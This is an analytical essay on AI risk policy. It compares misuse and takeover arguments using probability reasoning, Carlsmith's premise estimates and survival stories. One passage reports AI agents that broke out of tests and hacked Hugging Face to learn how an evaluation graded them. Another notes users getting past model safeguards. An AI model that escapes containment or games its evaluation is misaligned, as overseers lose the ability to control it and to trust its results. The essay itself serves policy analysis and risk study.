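# Why arguments with fewer premises win wider assent in AI risk policy

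## The claim and the two arguments it compares

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) give different reasons, some of which require more assumptions than others. One common warning is that AI will help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Another is that machines more capable than people will escape human control. A listener can take the warning about weapons seriously without any view on whether machines will ever match human intelligence. Some writers on AI policy conclude that an argument that assumes less will persuade more people, including those who find talk of superhuman machines silly.

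A premise is a claim that an argument assumes to reach its conclusion. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord that the smoke alarm in the hall stays silent when there is smoke, that landlords should replace alarms that stay silent, and that he should therefore replace this one. The first two claims are her premises, and the third is her conclusion. Her argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true. If the alarm works and the tenant has been testing it wrongly, her argument is still valid, but it isn't sound.

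Assent is a person's acceptance of a claim or policy, whatever their reasons. The landlord may assent because he believes the tenant, because his insurer wants new alarms, or because he is tired of her emails. A claim's credibility is how probable it is given the evidence. If three neighbors each hold a smoking match under the alarm and hear nothing, the claim that the alarm is dead becomes more credible. If thirty neighbors sign the letter without testing the alarm, the landlord will probably give in, but the claim is no more probable than before.

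Now suppose the tenant adds that the wiring in the walls will catch fire this winter. A landlord who thinks the wiring is fine may throw away the whole letter, although nothing about the alarm has changed.

### The misuse argument and the takeover argument

The misuse argument is the argument that governments should regulate AI because it helps people cause mass harm in specific fields. In its short form it has three premises and a conclusion:

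1. Some AI systems materially help people cause mass harm in a specific field, such as biology or hacking.
2. Some people who want to cause that harm will get access to those systems.
3. Affordable measures would reduce the harm.
4. So governments should take those measures.

"Materially" refers to what researchers call uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what other tools already give. A chatbot that repeats alarming material from a library book gives no uplift. Nothing on the list requires a machine that has its own goals or can do everything a person can. The list is short partly because some assumptions are left unstated, and a careful critic could make it longer by adding them.

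The takeover argument is that governments should regulate AI because advanced systems may pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Its proponents expect developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost everything humans can, and then much more capable systems. They expect some of these systems to have aims their makers did not intend and enough power to act on them.

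Proponents and critics divide this argument in various ways. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, starts from the premise that AGI is possible and that someone will build it, then discusses how such a system could be misaligned, meaning that it has the wrong aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version has six premises. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, concludes that humanity should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. Even the central term, control, is unsettled. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, complain that people write at length about losing control of AI without first establishing what control is.

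The premises of the misuse argument concern what malicious people want, what they can get hold of, and what countermeasures cost, so they are not a subset of the takeover argument's premises. A person can therefore accept the longer takeover argument and reject the shorter misuse argument. For example, someone might expect AGI soon, fear it, and still think that today's chatbots add little to what a terrorist can find online.

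*How I Approach AI Policy* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) shows that doubt about regulation can be unrelated to doubt about AGI. It says that people in AI policy mean radically different things by "AI". Some mean systems that could do all human cognitive labor, and others mean "really good LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). It holds that the language models of 2025 either gave regulators little to worry about or raised problems that existing law and institutions could adapt to. A reader who agrees will resist the conclusion of the misuse argument, whatever they think about AGI.

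### The appeal to AGI skeptics

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, takes the opposite view, that people who doubt AGI should accept the misuse argument. It accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI, but argues that others do not. An expert who wants to create a new bioweapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. Cyberattacks at scale don't require general intelligence either, and neither does helping an amateur build a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. Because AI progress has been jagged, with models far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, the article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It describes these as threats that "even AGI skeptics should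 be deeply concerned about".

The author also suggests why talk of AGI loses an audience. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so a listener can dismiss the worry as undefined. The bar is also so high that AGI feels remote. In the author's view, many people therefore come to treat every catastrophic risk from AI as part of the same distant speculation and stop listening.

That is plausible, but the author cites no survey or experiment to support it. The claim about skeptics is also about what they *should* accept, and finding out whether they do accept it requires reading what they have written.

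### Who the skeptics are and what they doubt

An AGI skeptic is someone who doubts that AGI is near, possible or a useful concept. People who hold one of these doubts often don't hold the others.

The best-known version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" is less dismissive than it may sound. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea, and argue that mice, humans and future machines cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans have always gained from tools that now include AI.

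They also reject "fast takeoff", a sudden runaway jump in what AI can do to the world. New methods have to become products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work, which takes decades. Their historical example is the electric dynamo. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had yet to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They doubt that AGI marks a fixed point, at least if it means a system that can do all economically valuable work. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to others, so the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing.

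What Narayanan and Kapoor accept matters as much for the misuse argument. They think AI capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely. *AI as Normal Technology* splits the path to disaster into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they put their hopes in alignment, the effort to give powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can block it, because institutions decide what to hand over to machines and generally demand a record of good behavior first. A system that took orders absurdly literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with much.

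For this reason they call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether it is zero, but research could settle the question. Their comparison is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They are questioning whether the takeover argument's premises are credible, and their objection would stand regardless of how many people found the argument persuasive.

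Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse differently. In their example, an attacker has a model write a persuasive email, and the model has no way to tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests is a brittle defense and will remain one. That comes close to granting the first two premises of the misuse argument. They disagree with many of its advocates about the third premise, which concerns what measures would work, because they would put the main defenses outside the model. So the Transformer author is right about these two skeptics on the first two premises, but not on the conclusion.

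### What skeptics were saying in late 2026

A year and a half of fast progress in AI changed Narayanan and Kapoor's minds on some points. They wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) in response to a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of tests. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had given too little weight to jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks. They now call cyberoffense an urgent risk and want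 investment in defenses against other specific dangers, including biological ones.

The incidents also complicate the Transformer author's division. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that the agents escaped control while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If they are right, a small loss of control can happen without AGI. The takeover argument requires a large and lasting loss of control, which they still don't expect. They take the early, clumsy and very public failures as support for their view that danger arrives gradually enough for people to react.

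By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and said they took recursive self-improvement seriously, meaning AI that automates AI research. They still think institutions will set the pace of social change. Their first tests suggested that agents could not yet do open-ended research, as expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of AGI as a concept and of sudden transformation, but not of AI in general. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics", and defended the framework as correct unless some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs.

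Others have changed their views less. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, calls the story of machines rising up "complete and absolute nonsense" in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He wants the public to focus on near-term, obvious risks such as cybersecurity. He is close to the reader the Transformer piece was written for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the AGI story to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence on debate a scandal.

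Archer and Suhendra (2026) raise a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an order once the order had become absurd, so a machine that ruins the world by following instructions too single-mindedly is not general. Defenders of the takeover argument can answer that a system might understand what people meant and still pursue something else. But the objection hardly applies to misuse. Archer and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which carry forward whatever story they are given without questioning it. By that description, a model would also carry forward a story started by someone who wants to poison a city.

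Doubt about AI's reliability threatens the misuse argument more. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models are unreliable. Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who looks for the technology's breaking points, calls the machine "hopelessly stupid" in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. Anyone who agrees has reason to question whether AI helps attackers at all. The doubt isn't decisive, because an unreliable tool can still be useful to someone who can keep trying after many failures, as hackers often can. People who doubt AI's reliability can also support regulation. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus wanted more than companies' own promises.

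People who only doubt that AGI is *near* may barely disagree with the proponents of the takeover argument. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, but both thought the situation was serious enough to need a real plan. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* likewise says that AI firms are not very close to building a threatening system, but that they must eventually deal with the existential risk if they mean to build one.

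### Three claims that people run together

The lesson that opened this discussion contains three claims:

- Arguments with fewer premises win more assent.
- They win it because they assume less.
- Their conclusions are therefore more credible.

Surveys, experiments and records of votes and signatures can test the claim about assent directly, and it could turn out false. Salvaggio thinks the existential risk movement has been far more successful than the skeptics at persuading lawmakers and journalists, because decades of science fiction prepared people for its story. This is weak evidence, since he is reporting his own experience of policy discussions. But if he is right, a long argument can win wide assent when its premises are already familiar.

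The claim that fewer premises cause wider assent is harder to test. If a poll found that the misuse argument was the more popular of the two, other differences could explain the result. The misuse argument involves human villains, known weapons and remedies that resemble existing law, and it may support milder measures than a halt to AGI. A fair test would keep the subject and the proposed policy the same and vary only how much the audience had to assume.

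Skeptics, too, see the appeal of making few assumptions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the core of their thesis "a very weak claim" and think many people already share it without saying so. But they also noticed that some readers found the thesis almost tautological and looked for something more specific to argue with.

An argument's credibility depends on how probable its premises are jointly and on whether the people who agree with it had separate reasons to agree, so a poll alone can't settle the claim about credibility. Thirty signatures on the tenant's letter would be good evidence about the smoke alarm if each neighbor had tested it independently.

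## What probability theory says about the number of premises

The conjunction rule in probability theory gives solid support to the preference for short arguments. Under this rule, two claims can't be more probable together than either one is alone. If there is a 90% chance that the tenant's smoke alarm is dead, and a 90% chance that landlords should replace dead alarms, the chance that both claims are true is at most 90%. People often break the rule when a detailed story sounds convincing.

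The exact figure comes from a formula:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

"P(B given A)" means the probability of B assuming A is true. When A has no bearing on B, the claims are independent and P(B given A) equals P(B), so the probability that both claims about the alarm are true is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. When the claims tend to be true together, that probability is closer to 90%.

In a conjunctive argument, the conclusion requires several conditions to all hold. Adding a condition either lowers the chance that they all hold or leaves it unchanged.

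### A floor under the conclusion

A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 90% has an uncertainty of 10%. The conjunction rule covers only the premises, but the logician Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false, because the sum double-counts cases in which two premises are false.

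With three premises at 90% each, the uncertainties add up to 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% probable. With six such premises they add up to 60%, and the guarantee drops to 40%. With ten, the guarantee is gone. The chance that all the premises hold depends on how their failures overlap:

| How the premises fail | All of three hold | All of six hold |
|---|---|---|
| Never together (the worst case) | 70% | 40% |
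| Independently | 73% | 53% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |

These figures are lower bounds on the conclusion's probability, since a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, the landlord should replace the tenant's alarm if it is fifteen years old, even if it works perfectly. The conclusion's full probability includes such cases. If the premises are independent and the conclusion has an even chance of being true when they don't all hold, its probability is 86% with three premises and 77% with six. The difference is about 10 points, down from 20.

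A policy conclusion usually has more than one argument supporting it, so a person who gives up on the takeover argument may still have good reasons to want AI companies regulated.

### Belief and plausibility

If a listener thinks there is a 73% chance that the premises all hold, the other 27% is the chance that at least one premise is false, and the conclusion may still be true in that case. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers terms that distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it. In the paper's technical sense, Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance is the difference between the two.

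His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides can't produce a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3.

He also imagines an 80% reliable witness who accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness gives no information either way. Arguments work much like witnesses. If a valid argument is the only evidence anyone has, and its premises hold with probability 73%, then Belief in the conclusion is 73% and Plausibility is still 100%, because the failure of an argument for a claim isn't evidence against the claim.

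How people treat the remaining confidence makes a large difference when they combine several sources. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. If they represent evidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling the experts' disagreement.

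Belief and Plausibility look like a lower and an upper bound on probability. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when the sources conflict, and that the rules for combining them sometimes give strange results. The inputs are also still guesses. The terms are useful mainly because they keep people from treating a weak argument for a risk as evidence of safety. Someone who finds the takeover argument 5% convincing may have evidence against a takeover, or may simply not know.

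### Why counting premises misleads

Anyone can shorten an argument by joining its premises with "and". "The alarm stays silent when there is smoke, and landlords should replace alarms that stay silent" is a single premise, but it is exactly as doubtful as the two it replaces taken together. A critic can also make the same argument look longer by splitting its claims into pieces, without changing the probability that they are all true.

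Logical strength does affect probability. One claim is stronger than another if it entails the other and the other doesn't entail it. "An AI system will help someone make a pandemic virus by 2030" is stronger than "an AI system will someday help someone make a dangerous germ", so it can't be more probable. A longer list of premises can also be safer than a shorter one if each of its premises is less uncertain. Six premises with an uncertainty of 5% each give the same floor, 70%, as three with 10% each, and six with less than 5% each give a higher floor.

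This way of ranking claims works only when one entails the other. The misuse argument's premises don't entail the takeover argument's, or vice versa, so someone can fear AGI and still doubt that chatbots give terrorists any uplift. We therefore can't conclude that the misuse argument is more credible without estimating how probable each set of premises is.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that the takeover argument needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defenses establishes one strong enough. If he is right, the takeover argument lacks support for a premise it needs, whether its proponents write it with six premises or two.

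### The same sums applied to an audience

The same arithmetic applies to assent if we replace the probability of a premise with the share of an audience that accepts it. Suppose 80% of people accept each premise, and people assent to the conclusion only if they accept every premise. If accepting one premise has nothing to do with accepting another, 51% of the audience assents to an argument with three premises and 26% to one with six, so only the shorter one wins a majority. This is the best case for the view that assuming less persuades more people.

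Now suppose that the same 20% reject every premise and the other 80% accept them all. Then 80% accept the whole set, whether it has three premises or six. A mixed audience falls between this case and full independence. If 10% reject every premise and the rest judge each one independently, with 80% of the whole audience still accepting each premise, about 63% accept all three premises and 44% accept all six.

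Adding a premise therefore loses only the people who doubt it but accept all the others. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy already rejects the takeover argument at the start, so a later premise about how hard such a system is to align doesn't change whether he accepts the argument. Surveys can measure how far AI researchers' beliefs cluster in this way.

One unpopular premise can also reduce assent more than several popular ones. If only 30% of people accept that AI gives attackers real uplift, at most 30% will accept the whole misuse argument, however short it is. If an argument has six premises, and 90% of people accept each one independently of the others, about 53% will accept all six.

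The model assumes that people either accept or reject each premise, but most people probably have degrees of confidence, which can make the result more extreme. Suppose everyone gives each premise an 80% chance, treats the premises as independent, and assents to an argument when its premises are more likely than not to all be true. Everyone then assents to the argument with three premises, at 51%, and nobody assents to the one with six. Real audiences are less uniform, and many people back a policy without following any argument for it.

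### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the takeover argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve.

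Each of his premises concerns what will happen by 2070, and he estimates each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, went through the same list:

| Premise | Carlsmith | All so far (Carlsmith) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
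| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

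Carlsmith's figures multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

His reasons show how much judgment goes into each figure. He gives the premise about incentives only 80% because collections of specialized tools might do most of the work without any system that plans. He gives the premise about difficulty 40% because he thinks developers don't directly control the goals of the systems they train, yet ordinary testing might catch many bad systems before anyone uses them. The next premise involves $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gives the fifth premise 40% too, because a disaster of that size would still be far from the end of human power.

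Carlsmith tells readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His lowest and highest reasonable estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities of about 0.1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also says that the whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this kind are generally wrong. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, at least doubling it, although the number of premises had not changed.

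His appendix restates the argument with three premises:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%).
- Unsafe ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These multiply to 4.6%, nearly the same as before. The figure for difficulty is lower than in the long version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build. The match is weak evidence that the number of premises makes no difference, since Carlsmith was deliberately keeping his own figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. A later edition, described in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is less than half as long, but it cuts the text rather than the number of premises.

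Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, used the three-premise version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares and Carlsmith judged the same three premises, so the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes entirely from their beliefs about AI.

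The argument also has natural divisions other than Carlsmith's six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps his premises onto its own claims and notes that the two sets aren't identical. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith makes a related property, strategic awareness, part of his definition of the systems he is worried about rather than a premise.

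### The multiple stage fallacy

Many people who accept the takeover argument think this method gives probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named the error the multiple stage fallacy. He argues that someone can make almost any event look unlikely by breaking it into many stages, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplying.

Treating positively correlated stages as independent makes their joint probability look too low. Suppose a mountain road is either open all week or closed all week, with even chances. The chance that you can drive it on all five days is 50%, because if it is open on Monday, it is open on the other four days. Multiplying five 50% chances together gives only 3%. People who estimate the later stages of an argument often fail to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.

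Another source of error is a reluctance to use extreme numbers. If six premises each deserve 95%, the probability that all of them are true is 74%. A cautious person who never goes above 80% will put it at 26%. The error grows with the number of premises. Giving each premise 85% when 90% is right lowers the combined probability from 73% to 61% with three premises, and from 53% to 38% with six.

The third complaint is that the list may treat a stage as required when the outcome could happen without it. In April 2021, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, raised this kind of point in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's post announcing the report. He noted that Carlsmith treated the probability that all six premises are true as roughly equal to the total risk. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying his premises' probabilities gives a lower bound on the total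 risk, since a laboratory might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two.

On the method itself, the defenders of multiplication have the better of the argument. The formula at the start of this section extends to any number of claims:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

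That equation is always true, so multiplying can't be a fallacy when each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith sets up his estimates that way. He says, for example, that trillion-dollar damage becomes much more likely once he assumes that there are strong incentives and that safe systems are much harder to build. Restatements of his argument can drop these conditions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* presents the premises as unconditional claims and says so. That is fine for examining them one at a time, but multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give the right answer only if the premises were independent.

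Carlsmith also points out that a short list of premises can mislead. Some events require many conditions, and reducing an argument to one or two premises, or guessing the conclusion's probability directly, may hide how many must hold.

The fallacy charge is therefore about how people estimate, and the superforecasters' answers provide a little evidence on it. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. Multiplying their median answers to the separate premises gives 0.2%, which is lower, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's complaint is right. But the median of a group's products needn't equal the product of its medians, so part of the gap may come from the way the answers were pooled.

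Splitting up the question also showed where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, which their totals of 5% and 1% could not. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. They thought it fairly likely that developers would build dangerous systems, but very unlikely that those systems would disempower humanity. They gave the final premise 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%, though he regards much of that disagreement as more about ethics than forecasting.

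Soares would still say the usual numbers are too low. He thought even his own 77% was "a bit too low", probably because he had made quick estimates without allowing for the fallacy, and because some disasters wouldn't satisfy all three premises. Correcting for a bias this way is reasonable if the bias is real, but someone who already expects catastrophe can also use the correction to raise any figure they don't like.

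### Many routes to disaster

A disjunctive argument is one whose conclusion follows if any one of several conditions holds, so adding a condition can never make the conclusion less likely. Soares thinks that the takeover argument has this form and that people who list its premises have its structure backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he says he believes that humanity must thread a needle to survive, and complains that people take him to believe this about reaching catastrophe.

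Soares's list of what has to go right falls into three groups. First, the world must allow someone to use AGI for good, which requires a workable plan, a leading organization that accepts it and has enough time, and governments that don't wreck it. Second, researchers must solve alignment, which means seeing every lethal problem early enough to fix it. Third, the organization that builds AGI first must function well internally, with staff who can tell real solutions from fake ones, notice danger signs, and keep the technology from leaking. Because any one failure could be fatal, Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He excludes misuse from this figure because he thinks the remaining danger from it would be much easier to manage if humanity met all these conditions.

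One could object that Soares commits the multiple stage fallacy himself by multiplying humanity's chances of success until almost nothing is left. He accepts that the chance of survival is higher than the product, because his conditions are correlated: a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others. So he says that listing more problems can never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's handling of COVID-19. Most of his 90% therefore rests on one judgment about how competent people will be, and the long list of problems adds less than it seems to.

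The list of ways for companies to fail also omits a premise that everyone in the argument needs, which is that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter on the post, titotal, pointed out that Soares treats this as nearly certain without stating it. Bensinger answered that human intelligence is a low bar, citing the program AlphaGo Zero, which needed about three days of self-play to surpass what people had learned about Go over 2,500 years. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports a similar claim disjunctively: an AGI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough for it to outperform them quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that outperforming people at mathematics doesn't bring power unless institutions hand some over.

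The error Soares had to answer for is the reverse of Yudkowsky's. People can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and giving each a modest probability. If three routes to disaster each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 27%, or 1 − 0.9³. If all three depend on the same condition and happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%. If no two can happen together, it is 30%. Reluctance to use extreme numbers distorts the estimate here too, this time by making it too high. Someone who gives 10% to each of three independent routes that deserve 2% will report 27% when the right figure is about 6%.

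The misuse argument also has a disjunctive part, because its premise about uplift is true if AI helps attackers in even one field. Suppose that a hundred groups each have a 1% chance of carrying out a mass attack with the help of AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same flaw in the same model and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 1%, though the damage would be a hundred times as large as from a single attack. People can make the misuse argument look strong by counting attackers and fields, or weak by counting the steps that each attacker has to complete.

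### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the argument around on purpose. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. That is one premise fewer than the misuse argument has in its short form, though hardly anyone would say that it assumes less. They then ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

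- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The calculation therefore looks like Carlsmith's, with the chance that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, in place of the chance that each premise is true. If every story has a 50% chance of success when its turn comes, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Someone who puts most faith in alignment might give the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, and would get 21.6%. A range of 5% to 25% for every story gives a chance of destruction between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints the lower figure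 as 24%.)

Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof. A critic of Carlsmith can reject only the premise they find weakest, while a critic of the two-premise argument has to say which survival story they are counting on, and each story has problems. Heavy investment of money and talent in AI makes a technical plateau doubtful. A lasting ban would require rival countries to agree. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. In the paper's example, someone gives humanity an 80% chance of being saved by a technical plateau or a ban. To keep the risk of destruction under 5%, that person needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if both of those fail.

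Their figures also show that the size of a disagreement depends on whether it is described in terms of destruction or survival. An optimist who gives each story a 90% chance ends up with a 0.01% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance ends up with 66%, which is 6,561 times higher. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

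Whether the takeover argument is conjunctive or disjunctive thus depends partly on what one chooses to list. The two forms are logically interchangeable, because "all the safeguards fail" means the same as "it is false that at least one safeguard works." *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that the choice still biases people. It argues that Carlsmith's framing leads readers toward low estimates, because it presents the question as how humanity avoids a catastrophe, rather than how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

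The choice also determines which possibilities a careless list omits. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, makes this point in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the survival stories. An argument from premises tends to put the risk too low because it omits disasters that its author didn't think of, while a list of survival stories tends to put the risk too high because it omits escapes. Dung's example of a neglected escape is a world where many powerful AI systems, all with bad aims, keep one another in check.

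Another overlooked way to avoid catastrophe is the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which capabilities keep growing but institutions withhold power from unproven systems. None of the four stories describes it well. Someone who estimated the probabilities of the four stories without considering this future would overstate the risk, in the view of the skeptics the argument is meant to persuade.

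Dung recommends using both methods and treating the results as a lower and an upper bound. They are bounds only if the individual estimates are good, since even someone who thinks of every route can misjudge how likely each one is. But comparing the two results can expose a bad estimate. If a person's premises imply at least a 30% risk of catastrophe by some date, and the same person's survival stories imply at most 10% by that date, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

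## The unstated premises of the misuse argument

The short form of the misuse argument has three premises, but each one bundles several claims together. Written out in full, with biology as the example, the argument assumes that:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm with a disease.
2. They can get a capable AI model to help them, despite its safeguards.
3. The model helps them more than search engines and textbooks would.
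4. They lack knowledge, rather than laboratory skill or materials.
5. If they succeeded, they would kill or injure a very large number of people.
6. Existing defenses wouldn't stop or contain the attack.
7. The proposed measure would lower the risk on balance, even with open-weight models available.

Open-weight models are ones whose developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run a copy and try to remove its safeguards.

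The short form's premise about access covers both intent and access, and its premise about affordable measures corresponds to the last item. The other items on the list are all contained in the claim that AI "materially" helps people cause mass harm. If each of the seven premises deserves 90% confidence, the conclusion is only guaranteed to deserve at least 30%, compared with at least 70% for three such premises. Someone who gives each premise of the short form 90% may not have noticed how many claims they were agreeing to.

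After COVID-19, few people need convincing that a virus can kill millions. The other premises are more open to dispute.

### Intent and access

People who want to cause a pandemic are rare, so the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) relays Anthropic's September account of five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked them, but worrying research isn't proof that anyone meant to hurt people. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that one determined person can have both the intent and the patience, though he didn't work with a pathogen.

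People who intend to misuse AI may not be novices. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices, because experts will reach a dangerous level of ability first. Most of the human trials nevertheless study novices, who are easier to recruit.

The premise about access has firmer support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used commercial AI models on biology problems relevant to misuse, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards. The models dated from around mid-2025, so the figure may not hold for models with newer safeguards.

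### Uplift on a computer and in a laboratory

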